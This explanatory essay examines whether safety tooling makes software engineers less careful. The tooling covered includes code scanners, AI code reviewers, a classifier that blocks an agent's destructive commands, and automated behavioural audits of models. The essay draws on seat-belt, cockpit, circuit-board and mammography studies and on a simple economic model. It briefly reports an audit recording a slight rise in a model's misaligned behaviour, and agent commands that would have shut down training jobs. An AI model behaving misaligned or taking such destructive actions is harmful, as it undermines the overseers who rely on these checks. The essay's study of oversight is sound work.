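# Do developers become less or more careful when AI safety tools check their work?

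## What the tools check, and how carefulness is measured

Safety tooling is software that checks engineers' work, or the actions of their AI agents, for errors, security holes and unsafe model behaviour. It includes code scanners, which programmers have used for decades, and newer tools built on language models, such as code reviewers, classifiers that block dangerous commands, and automated tests of finished models. AI laboratories rely on these tools because code is now produced faster than people can read it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. The tools could plausibly make engineers less careful, because they expect the software to catch their mistakes, or more careful, because they know it will report them.

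### One day's work

On an ordinary day, an engineer at an AI laboratory might rewrite the part of the training code that filters out low-quality examples, with an AI agent doing most of the typing. The engineer then opens a pull request, which submits the change for review before it joins the shared code. First, a scanner compares the text with known patterns, such as a password left in a file or a call to an unsafe function. It checks the author's work only for the faults on its list.

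The next tool, an AI code reviewer, also checks the author's work. It is a language model that reads the change and comments on its faults. OpenAI uses one on every internal pull request. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that it can open the rest of the codebase and run code, whereas most earlier attempts gave the model little beyond the changed lines. Such a reviewer might point out that the new filter also discards every example in Portuguese, which no list of unsafe functions would reveal.

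A colleague then approves the change. The colleague is supposed to check the author's work and also judge the AI reviewer's comments, some of which are false alarms. Organizations disagree about whether to keep this step. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the company StrongDM, which instructs its agents that humans must not review code, with the security foundation OWASP and the Linux distribution Debian, whose guidelines require human review of every pull request. Meta's approach is between these two. Its RADAR system, described in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), combines fixed rules, a statistical risk score and an AI reviewer in sequence, and some changes that pass go into the shared code without a person having read them.

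Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to start a training run and clear away old jobs. By default, such agents have used a permission prompt to ask a person to approve each command. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier can now check the commands in place of the engineer. It lets safe commands through and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a session at the company in which the classifier flagged commands that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

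When the new model is ready, automated safety tests run on it. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a digest of one such test at Anthropic, describes an investigator model that puts the new model through about 2,300 simulated sessions and a judge model that scores its behaviour on roughly thirty dimensions. The tests check the model directly and the work of everyone who trained it indirectly. Anthropic's safety report for its model Mythos 5.1 records a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour in this audit. Someone still has to decide whether to read the transcripts or rely on the score alone.

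### Safety net and observer

A tool can act as a safety net, catching a fault before it does harm, and the developer may be the only person who ever hears of it. This gives the developer a reason to relax. A tool can also act as an observer whose findings reach colleagues or managers. A careless change then does some damage to the developer's reputation, so the developer has a reason to take more care, at least over whatever the tool records.

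Trębacz and colleagues report that many OpenAI engineers run the reviewer from their own command line before they share a change with anyone. Used this way, the model is only a safety net. If it posts the same comment on an open pull request, the whole team can read it.

Review by a colleague catches defects and also makes developers aware that someone will look at their work. Adams and colleagues list this awareness first among the purposes of review, saying that code authors keep their standards high because peers will examine their changes, and they mention catching defects second. A company that replaces the colleague with an AI reviewer could therefore catch as many defects, or even more, but lose the effect of being observed. Engineers' accounts in *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) fit this worry. Accountability to peers worked as a kind of social contract, but with a language model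 it shrank to the engineer's personal standards. Self-reported motives are weaker evidence than measurements of what people do, and a conscientious engineer's personal standards may be stricter than the team's. Still, a study in which people become less careful when using a private tool provides little evidence about a tool that feeds a manager's dashboard.

### Author, reviewer, supervisor

What counts as care also depends on the developer's role. An author shows care before submitting a change, by testing it and thinking about inputs that might break it. A reviewer shows it by reading someone else's change closely enough to find what is wrong. The supervisor of an AI agent has to judge the agent's commands, plans and finished work, often while busy with something else. One engineer may fill all three roles in a single morning.

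These people encounter the tools at different points in their work. An author writes code knowing that a scanner, an AI reviewer and a colleague will check it before it is merged. A reviewer sees the code after the tools have run, and an empty list of comments may suggest that there is nothing to find. A supervisor makes many small decisions in response to permission prompts, nearly all of them routine. An author might become less careful while the reviewer stays as careful as before, or the reverse, so a study of one cannot establish how the tools affect the other.

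Agents have blurred the line between author and supervisor, because an author who submits an agent's code may never have worked through it. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that programmers used to find out when they did not understand code, because they could not change it successfully. When an agent makes the change and it passes the automated tests, the person can approve it while wrongly believing that they understand it.

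### Measures of care

Nobody can observe carefulness directly, so researchers measure things they expect to go with it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of 36 people programming with a coding agent, sorts these into perceived oversight (how careful and successful people thought they were), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found the fault and dealt with it). Results on the three measures can differ widely.

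Effective oversight comes closest to what an employer cares about. Its standard measure is the catch rate, the share of real faults that a person, a tool or both together detect. Calculating this share requires knowing how many faults there were, so researchers use planted defects, which are faults inserted on purpose. In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted bugs into code and then rated whether a written critique had caught a particular bug chosen in advance. However, planted defects may be easier or harder to catch than accidental ones, and people who suspect a test may look more carefully than usual.

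A combined catch rate can also hide a collapse in human care. Suppose that a reviewer working alone finds 50 of 100 planted defects, and that a tool finds 70. With the tool running, the reviewer finds only 3 of the 30 it missed. Together they catch 73, and a manager who looks at the total will be pleased. The number that exposes the change is the residual catch rate, the share of the faults missed by the tool that the person still finds, which here is 10%. If *t* is the tool's catch rate and *r* the residual catch rate, and if people act on everything the tool finds, then

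combined catch rate = *t* + (1 − *t*) × *r*

With *t* at 70%, the pair catches more faults than the unaided reviewer's 50%, even if the reviewer adds nothing. With a weaker tool that finds 30%, the pair catches fewer than the unaided reviewer if *r* is below about 29%. A low *r* doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers have become less careful, because the faults a tool misses may be harder to find. The fair comparison is with people who search for those same faults without the tool.

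Catch rates need to be read alongside false alarms, because a reviewer can score well by objecting to everything. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* notes that a model scores higher on catching bugs when it writes long critiques that cover many points, so the raters also recorded invented bugs and nitpicks. False alarms also take up people's attention. Trębacz and colleagues value a comment as the chance that it is right times the cost it saves, minus the cost of having a person verify it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the damage a false alarm does. On that basis, they accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms.

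Behavioural measures are easier to collect, but each can reflect something other than care. Time spent is among the better ones. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, it separated participants who found hidden defects from those who missed them much more clearly than confidence did, although those who found a defect also had to spend time repairing it. Review time can also depend on how confusing the code is and how expert the reader is. The rate of eye fixations, or pauses of the gaze on one spot, was not consistently related to success. Successful searches had fewer fixations per minute across the whole group, but more among people who caught one defect and missed another. Keystrokes are misleading because careful reading leaves almost no trace in a log, and the successful participants spent a larger share of their time not typing.

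Another common proxy for care is the number of comments reviewers write. Bodkin and colleagues track human review comments per line of code in open-source AI projects. A falling rate could mean that reviewers are inattentive, that the code is cleaner, or that changes are longer and full of routine material. It is even harder to tell from the record whether anyone dealt with the comments. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that accepts a quantity of −3 when it should reject zero and below. A reviewer objects. Someone then reformats the lines, which makes the comment outdated even though the function behaves as before. A later repair rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. If outdated comments were counted as resolved, the reformatting would have been recorded as a success. The share of an AI reviewer's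 comments that lead to a code change has the opposite flaw as a measure of care, because an author who obeys every comment, including the wrong ones, scores 100%.

Approval rates are perhaps the most ambiguous measure of carefulness, because a rising rate could mean better code or weaker scrutiny. When GitHub reported that developers with its coding assistant had 15% more of their pull requests merged, the software consultancy Thoughtworks asked in *Complacency with AI-generated code* (2024) whether this was good news or a sign that people trusted the AI too much. Comparing approval rates for different kinds of request helps a little. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which might only mean that most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits, so they do refuse things when they engage with them, though a plan also gives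 them more to disagree with. How often people step in to correct an agent is also ambiguous, because, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, the person who intervenes may have understood the code or merely seen it fail.

The remaining measure is the number of faults that escape review and surface later as reverted changes, bug fixes or outages. These faults do real harm, but catching them depends on both the tool and the person, so the number can fall even as people become less careful. It also depends on which changes the tool reviews. Adams and colleagues report that changes that RADAR reviews are reverted at a third of the usual rate and cause production incidents at a fiftieth of the usual rate. But RADAR's rules and risk score direct it towards low-risk changes, so some of the gap would exist even if its AI reviewer contributed nothing.

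Self-reports are easy to collect but mostly poor measures of carefulness. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed a hidden defect. Ratings of thoroughness were more reliable, but only for comparing the same person across tasks.

### When less care is a fault

Researchers have several names for what may go wrong, and people often use them interchangeably. Automation complacency means checking an automated system, or the work it covers, less closely than its reliability warrants. For example, a reviewer might skim a long pull request because an AI reviewer that often misses serious faults left no comments. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) ties complacency to conditions in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as they often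 do for most programmers.

Automation bias means letting a tool's output replace one's own search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it a little more broadly, as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting contrary information. Automation bias produces two kinds of error, and Spinellis gives a software example of each. An error of omission is overlooking a problem that the tool also missed, such as a missing error handler that no comment mentioned. An error of commission is accepting flawed output from the tool, such as a suggested routine that duplicates one already in the codebase.

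Risk compensation is taking less care because a safeguard has lowered the expected harm from carelessness. A developer who skips the local tests because the scanner will run anyway is compensating, perhaps deliberately. Habituation is the weakening of a response through repetition, and it requires no such calculation. For example, a developer reads the first permission prompt of the morning but clicks through the sixtieth without reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". The difference matters because showing fewer prompts might prevent habituation but would not change the behavior of a developer who has worked out that carelessness is now less risky.

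Developers who check less because they have a tool are at fault only if they cut back further than its reliability justifies. If a scanner finds every password left in the code, an engineer who stops looking for passwords loses nothing and has time for other things. But the engineer would be at fault for also no longer looking for errors of logic, which the scanner doesn't cover. Judging whether someone has cut back too far requires some idea of how much checking would have been right. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* scores each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation and compares what operators did with the best option. By this standard, an operator can miss a failure without having been complacent.

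Developers seldom have the figures to do the same. They may know that a tool is good without knowing how often it misses the kind of fault in front of them, and they can easily read too much into a clean review. A tool tuned to avoid false alarms will leave out some faults it detected with low confidence. Trębacz and colleagues, who deliberately tuned theirs this way, warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

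## Theory: how much care a checked engineer has reason to take

An engineer who checks a change spends time to reduce the number of faults. A tool changes this trade-off because it would catch some of those faults anyway. Economists have studied similar problems since the 1970s, mostly involving cars, medicine bottles and insurance. A small model of the same kind, with invented numbers, illustrates when a tool gives an engineer reason to take less care and when it gives reason to take more.

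### One engineer and one tool

Suppose that an engineer spends *e* hours checking a change before submitting it, and that the change still contains a fault with probability *p(e)*, which falls as *e* rises. A tool then catches a share *d* of the faults. A fault that escapes costs the engineer *L*, measured in hours, for the night spent repairing an outage and the embarrassment afterwards. A fault that the tool catches costs the engineer *s*, which covers the repair and whatever colleagues think when they see the report. The engineer chooses the *e* that makes the total expected cost smallest:

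*e* + *p(e)* × [(1 − *d*)*L* + *ds*]

The part in square brackets, *K*, is the average loss from leaving a fault in. With no tool, *K* equals *L*. The engineer has reason to keep checking until another hour would reduce the expected loss by less than the hour is worth, and that point comes sooner when *K* is lower. A better tool changes the loss from *L* to *s* for some faults, so it lowers both *K* and the engineer's reason to take care if *s* is below *L*, and raises both if *s* is above *L*.

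Whether a tool acts as a safety net or an observer depends on the size of *s*, which is close to zero if the engineer runs the tool privately and may be large if the whole team can read its findings.

For a numerical example, let *p(e)* = 0.2exp(−*e*) and *L* = 100 hours. An unchecked change then has a one in five chance of containing a fault, and each hour of checking cuts the remaining chance by about 63%. The best effort is *e* = ln(0.2*K*).

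| Situation | Hours of checking | Changes submitted with a fault | Changes with an escaped fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 3.0 | 1% | 1% |
| Tool catches 80%, *s* = 0 | 1.4 | 5% | 1% |
| Tool catches 80%, *s* = 50 | 2.5 | 1.7% | 0.33% |
| Tool catches 80%, *s* = 150 | 3.3 | 0.7% | 0.14% |

When *s* is zero, the engineer submits five times as many faults and the tool removes four fifths of them, so the same number get through as before. The tool's only benefit is that the engineer saves 1.6 hours on every change.

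At *s* = 50, the engineer is less careful than without the tool, but only a third as many faults escape. So if a study finds that engineers check less, their software is not necessarily getting worse.

Setting *s* at 150 makes being caught worse for the engineer than letting the fault through. This can happen because a fault that causes an outage six months later may be hard to trace to anyone, while a review comment appears the same afternoon under the author's name. An engineer in that position has reason to check harder, but would also prefer that the tool miss any remaining faults, which a manager would not want.

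### Partial, full and more than full offset

The exact cancellation at *s* = 0 is specific to the exponential curve. On that curve, 1% of changes carry an escaped fault with any tool that catches up to 95% of faults. Above 95%, the engineer has already stopped checking and can't become less careful, so improving the tool further does make the code safer.

Let *p(e)* = 0.2/(1 + *e*), so the first hour of checking prevents many more faults than later hours do. Without a tool, the engineer spends about 3.5 hours, and 4.5% of changes carry an escaped fault. With the 80% tool and *s* = 0, the engineer spends one hour, and 2% of changes carry one. If the engineer still spent 3.5 hours, the figure would be 0.9%. Checking less therefore loses about three tenths of the improvement the tool would otherwise bring.

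A tool can also increase the number of faults that escape. If *p(e)* = 0.2exp(−*e*²/2), the first few minutes of checking achieve almost nothing, as when a reader has to understand a whole module before noticing anything wrong with it. On this curve the same tool cuts effort from 2.8 hours to 2.1, and escaped faults rise from 0.35% of changes to 0.49%. All three curves are plausible, so we have to measure how much of a tool's benefit people offset by checking less, because theory can't settle it.

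### Seat belts, airbags and automatic brakes

The most famous measurement is by the economist Sam Peltzman. In the 1960s the US government began requiring seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features in new cars. A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to avoid one, and can arrive sooner by driving faster. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, judged the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking. Another of his 1975 papers, summarized in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), went further and concluded that the rules had not affected the highway death rate. Deaths of people inside cars had fallen, but deaths of pedestrians and motorcyclists had risen.

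Critics objected to the study's statistics. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, published with his reply, argues that he chose some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors, and that his equations for deaths over time were too unstable to support predictions. Peltzman later conceded much of this. In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He adds that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response in particular cases.

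Pedestrians and cyclists offer a cleaner test, because a seat belt does nothing for them. If belts make drivers less careful, more people outside the car should die. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used the different dates at which US states adopted belt laws. It found that belts save lives, though fewer than the government's road safety agency had estimated, and no significant support for compensating behaviour. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for being unbelted were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among car occupants, while the main estimates for people outside the car were close to zero. Some alternative calculations did point towards risk compensation. When Anderson and colleagues weighted states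 by population, three of four estimates linked the tightening of an existing law to more deaths outside the car. It remains possible that riskier driving offsets a small part of the lives saved by belts, but very unlikely that it offsets all of them.

In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) think that many researchers still underestimate drivers' responses. They note that crash tests and studies of police accident reports suggest that seat belts cut deaths by 40 to 60%, whereas studies of whole states suggest about 10%. They attribute the gap to methods that look only at crashes and ignore changes in driving. But they acknowledge that the studies measure different quantities, and this difference could account for much of the gap. A seat-belt law changes the habits of only some drivers. If a belt cuts its wearer's risk of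 death by 45%, and a law raises belt use from 50% to 70%, deaths fall by about 12% even if nobody drives differently.

There is stronger evidence for the offset claim with other devices. Maheshri and Winston cite their earlier study with Fred Mannering, in which riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. The Fraser Institute describes a 2010 study of NASCAR races in which a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, while the number of accidents per race rose. Racing drivers are rewarded for using any extra safety to go faster, so an offset should be most likely among them. An engineering team under pressure to ship may have incentives closer to theirs than to those of ordinary drivers.

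Driver-assistance systems resemble safety tools more than seat belts do, because they brake or sound a warning before an accident happens. In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) followed every car registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 and compared versions of the same model with and without such systems. The systems reduced accidents by 11 to 14% and fatal single-vehicle accidents by about a third. The estimated effect on fatal multi-vehicle accidents was close to zero but very uncertain, ranging from 22% fewer accidents to 28% more.

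These figures already include the effects of any texting or daydreaming that the systems encouraged. The study therefore can't show whether drivers became less alert or, if they did, how much that reduced the benefit. Maheshri and colleagues note that warnings might also prompt people to drive more safely. The result does show that software that catches human errors can leave people safer after they have adjusted to it.

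### Bottle caps and insurance

In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration required protective caps on aspirin and some other medicines. The economist Kip Viscusi (1984) called the danger in such rules the "lulling effect". In *The Lulling Effect*, he argued that the caps would reduce poisonings only if children did not come into more contact with the medicines, and that parents who found the caps hard to open might leave them off, making the bottle less safe than one with an ordinary lid.

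The software counterpart is a scanner that interrupts people so often that they switch it off. The model above treats *d* as a property of the tool, but *d* also depends on whether people leave the tool running. A manager who doesn't know that the scanner is off may relax without good reason.

Estimates of how much such rules improved safety differ. Viscusi (1985), in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, found no clear evidence that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's actions had improved safety, and concluded that any benefit was too small to estimate reliably. In *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, staff of the commission, which enforces the packaging rule, estimate that child-resistant packaging saved about 700 children's lives, after allowing for the general decline in accidental deaths of children and changes in how much medicine people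 took. Lulling could have reduced that benefit without eliminating it. Viscusi's finding covers the commission's work as a whole, so it doesn't rule out a success with one product.

Insurers use the term moral hazard for the weaker incentive to take care when someone else takes on the risk. Insurance pays for harm and a scanner prevents it, but the insured customer and the checked engineer both have less to lose from a mistake. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) describes how insurers respond by making customers pay part of each claim, setting premiums by individual risk, monitoring behaviour, and refusing to pay after gross negligence.

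Making insurance customers pay part of each loss works like a positive *s*, because carelessness still costs them money when the insurance pays out. Trout argues that insurers' efforts can sometimes more than make up for moral hazard, leaving insured firms more careful than uninsured ones. Scholars accept that this happens occasionally but disagree about how often.

### Several checkers on one change

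When several checkers review the same change, their combined catch rate depends on how much their misses overlap. For one tool and one person, this rate is *d* + (1 − *d*) × *r*, as before, where *d* is the tool's catch rate and *r* is the share of the tool's misses that the person catches.

If the reviewer were equally likely to catch a fault whether or not the tool had missed it, *r* would equal the reviewer's unaided catch rate. That independence is rarely a safe assumption. For example, if 50 faults are plain and 50 are subtle, the tool and the reviewer might each find 40 of the plain faults and 10 of the subtle ones when working alone. Each would have a catch rate of 50%, and independence would give them a combined rate of 75%. But the tool leaves 10 plain faults and 40 subtle ones. A reviewer who reads as closely as they would alone finds 8 of each, so *r* is 32% and the combined rate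 is 66%.

If the reviewer then relaxes and finds only half as many of the leftover faults, the residual catch rate drops to 16% and the combined rate to 58%. The pair misses nine extra faults because of shared blind spots and another eight because the reviewer searches less. So about half of the drop from the reviewer's unaided 50% to 16% is not due to carelessness. Overlap can also help the pair. If a scanner spots the passwords that people skim past, the remaining faults are ones people are better at finding, and *r* can then exceed the unaided rate.

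After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan sets out Sagan's three reasons in *How a System Backfires*. The first is the common-mode error, a single failure that defeats every layer at once. A spare engine helps an aircraft when another engine stops, but it can also catch fire and bring the aircraft down. Similarly, an extra guard might be working for the attackers. The second reason is social shirking, in which each guard does less because the others are there. The third is overcompensation, in which people respond to added safety by taking more risks, much like Peltzman's drivers.

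Shirking bears most directly on code review, and Sagan illustrated it with assumed numbers. In this example, described in Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards' failures are otherwise independent, two guards together are 84% effective, a third adds nothing, and a force of six is completely ineffective. Bunn instead assumed that each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The total then climbs to about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100%. No public data showed which version was right, so Bunn proposed measuring the effect in mock attacks.

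Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derives the shirking from incentives instead of assuming it. Every member of a team watches for the same error, and all suffer the same penalty if it gets through. As the team grows, each member has less reason to watch closely. The team may miss more errors or fewer, depending on how steeply the cost of monitoring rises as a member tries to miss fewer of them. A larger team is safer only if the elasticity of the marginal cost of monitoring, with respect to a member's chance of missing the error, is greater than 1.

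The same condition explains the results for the lone engineer on all three curves. The exponential curve has an elasticity of exactly 1, so the offset was complete. The curve 0.2/(1 + *e*) has an elasticity of 2, so part of the gain survived. The elasticity is below 1 on the curve where checking backfired.

Cheng's penalty falls on everyone equally, and nobody loses anything when a colleague catches the error, which corresponds to *s* = 0. Software teams can make a caught error count against the person who made it, because a review comment is attached to that person's change. Unlike a colleague, a tool doesn't check less carefully when someone else is also checking, so only the human might take less care. Experimenters have used a robot to test whether people put in less effort alongside a machine, as they do alongside other people.

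Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms. Adding guards reduced security because of common-mode errors, while shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they suggest that shared blind spots are at least as worrying as shirking. Shared blind spots may be especially dangerous when the same language model writes and reviews the code.

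### What the model omits

In the model, an hour of checking is equally productive with and without the tool. Bunn gives a reason to doubt this. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. With more colleagues, they might have stood and fought. Similarly, a reviewer faced with 3,000 changed lines may see no point in starting, but a tool that clears away the routine faults could make a careful reading seem worth the trouble. In that case, a better tool would raise care even with *s* at zero.

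Engineers also can't always stay attentive for as long as they plan to. An engineer may set aside three hours for checking and take in little during the last two. Staying attentive gets harder as faults get rarer. In the last row of the table, a colleague who reads every change after the tool has run would meet a surviving fault about once in 700 changes. Bunn mentions the struggle against complacency among people who guard against events that almost never occur, and recommends mock attacks partly because they expose weaknesses that can go unnoticed during years without incident.

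Engineers also have to guess *d*, and guessing too high lets more faults through. Suppose the exponential curve applies again, with *s* = 0, and the tool actually catches 80% of faults. An engineer who believes it catches 90% checks for only 0.7 hours, and 2% of changes then carry an escaped fault, twice as many as with no tool. An engineer who believes it catches 95% stops checking, and the figure rises to 4%. The increase depends on the relative error in the miss rate, so mistaking a miss rate of 20% for one of 10% doubles the number of faults that get through, even though the two rates are only 10 percentage points apart. An engineer who underrates the tool wastes time on extra checking, though the code comes out safer.

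Finally, *L* is the engineer's own loss, and other people may lose far more. Suppose an escaped fault causes a total loss of 10,000 hours, of which the engineer bears 100. On the exponential curve, an engineer who weighed the whole loss as their own would spend 7.6 hours on each change without the tool and 6.0 hours with it, so even a perfectly public-spirited engineer would relax somewhat. With the tool, an engineer who considers only their own loss goes from 3.0 hours to 1.4, and the expected total loss stays at 100 hours per change.

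A manager could correct this by raising *s*, if the company itself had enough at stake. But a company can't lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when its assets are too small to cover the harm it might cause, and Trout examines this problem among developers of the most advanced AI systems.

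## Experiments in other trades: people paired with automated checkers

For more than thirty years, psychologists have planted faults for pilots, factory inspectors and radiologists to find, to test whether people look less closely when they have an automated checker. The best of these experiments measure two things that the theory has to assume: how many of the faults the tool misses are still found by the person using it, and how many of those same faults people find without the tool.

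### Simulated cockpits

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, which they were supposed to catch. Its reliability stayed high or stayed low for some people, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

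After about 20 minutes, people with the constant automated routine were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine kept changing. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So they could see the failures but stopped looking for them when they had other things to do. Because this comparison is between two kinds of automation, it can't show whether either group did worse than people with no automation.

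*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a later experiment that made that comparison. In it, 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. Over the eight flights, 100 events called for a button press, for example when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right.

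Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges contradicted every one. According to Aviation Today (2000), the result should cause alarm about cockpit design. Yet the aided students handled more events correctly overall, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid helped them so much with the 88 events it got right. If people had behaved the same way with a worse aid, this advantage would have disappeared once the aid was wrong on about a fifth of events.

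On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, which makes it harder to attribute their misses to simple overconfidence. In the model of the lone engineer, someone who underrates a tool checks more than necessary, but these students still missed events that unaided students almost always caught. They also reported as much effort as the unaided group. The students who missed the most events tended to agree that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the task.

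Students in a laboratory have little training and nothing at stake, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave professional pilots the same kinds of opportunity to err in simulated flights. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there, a mistake that expertise may encourage. Pilots who felt personally accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It also found automation bias in teams, so adding a colleague does not reliably prevent it.

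### Circuit boards that a robot had already inspected

An experiment by Cymek and colleagues, reported in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), is the closest physical analogue to reviewing code that a tool has already checked. They asked 42 students to find cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. About half worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first, and they saw red marks around the defects it had found. They had to correct its marks and find any defects it had missed.

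The researchers had placed the robot's marks themselves, and the robot only appeared to inspect the images. They marked every defect in the first 240 images but left five of the 24 defects in the last 80 unmarked. Students working alone found 4.23 of those five on average, and students working after the robot found 3.30.

The groups differed in almost nothing else. The images were blurred except inside a small window that the student moved with the mouse, which let the researchers record where people looked without an eye tracker. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each image. Both spent about 19 seconds on each image early on and about 11 seconds by the end. They gave similar ratings of their effort, performance and sense of responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept searching the images in the same way but paid less attention to what they uncovered.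 They point to a similar finding among pilots, most of whom looked at a display showing the autopilot's mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong.

This makes it hard to measure care from activity logs. A reviewer could scroll through every file, spend the usual time and sincerely report being thorough, yet still find fewer faults.

The evidence is not strong, however. There were only five chances to miss a defect, and the reported *p*-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would put it slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The groups also had different amounts of practice. By the last block, the students working alone had faced 72 defects without any help, while the others had not seen any unmarked ones. The students who had help may have been less attentive, but they may also have been less skilled at spotting defects or had less reason to expect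 any.

These results are also in tension with the cockpit findings. Parasuraman and colleagues found no complacency when monitoring was the only task, but these students had only one task too. Watching for a malfunction may be easier than searching a crowded image for a hairline crack. If so, code review is probably more like inspecting circuit boards than monitoring a cockpit.

### Mammograms with wrong prompts

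Radiologists have used detection software to read mammograms (breast X-rays) for decades. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, tested an early version that marked suspicious areas. Twenty readers judged 60 cases with the software's output, and 19 others later judged the same cases without it. Half the cases contained cancer, and the researchers had chosen the cases so that the software was wrong about half of the cancers. Readers with the software detected a smaller share of cancers, and the difference was largest for cancers the software had failed to mark.

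The most quoted figures come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

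Those gaps are large, but they are differences between scores with bad advice and scores with good advice. A radiologist with no advice would probably score between the two, so part of each gap would come from good advice raising scores.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison with unaided reading. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers in the set that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

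Eye tracking showed that the readers' rate of fixations fell from 0.47 to 0.44 a second on the cancers that the AI missed. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) attributes the undetected cancers to reduced search effort. But a 6% drop in fixations seems a weak explanation for a detection rate that nearly halved. As with the circuit boards, most of the decline may come from how people interpreted what they looked at.

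Some of the fall may also have causes other than complacency. All the readers did the unaided round first. In the second round, they cleared 39% of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, up from 21%. Both the fall and this rise would follow if the readers had simply become more reluctant to recall anyone. Their eye movements are some evidence against this explanation, because they changed only when the AI was wrong.

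Three of the experiments allow a fair comparison. The middle column below is the residual catch rate.

| Experiment | Tool's misses that people caught with the tool | Same faults that people caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka: students, simulated flights | 59% | 97% |
| Cymek and colleagues: students, circuit boards | 66% | 85% |
| Taib and colleagues: screening readers, mammograms | 39% | 71% |

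Detection fell in all three experiments, but even the worst-affected group still caught two in five of the faults that its tool had missed.

### Less vigilant readers and better screening

People paired with an automated checker can catch a smaller share of the errors it misses than people working alone would, yet still get a better result overall. This happened with both Skitka's students and the circuit boards. In the last block of circuit boards, the robot marked 19 of 24 defects and the students working with it found an average of 3.3 more. Together they caught about 93%, if the students left the correct marks alone, compared with about 80% for people working alone.

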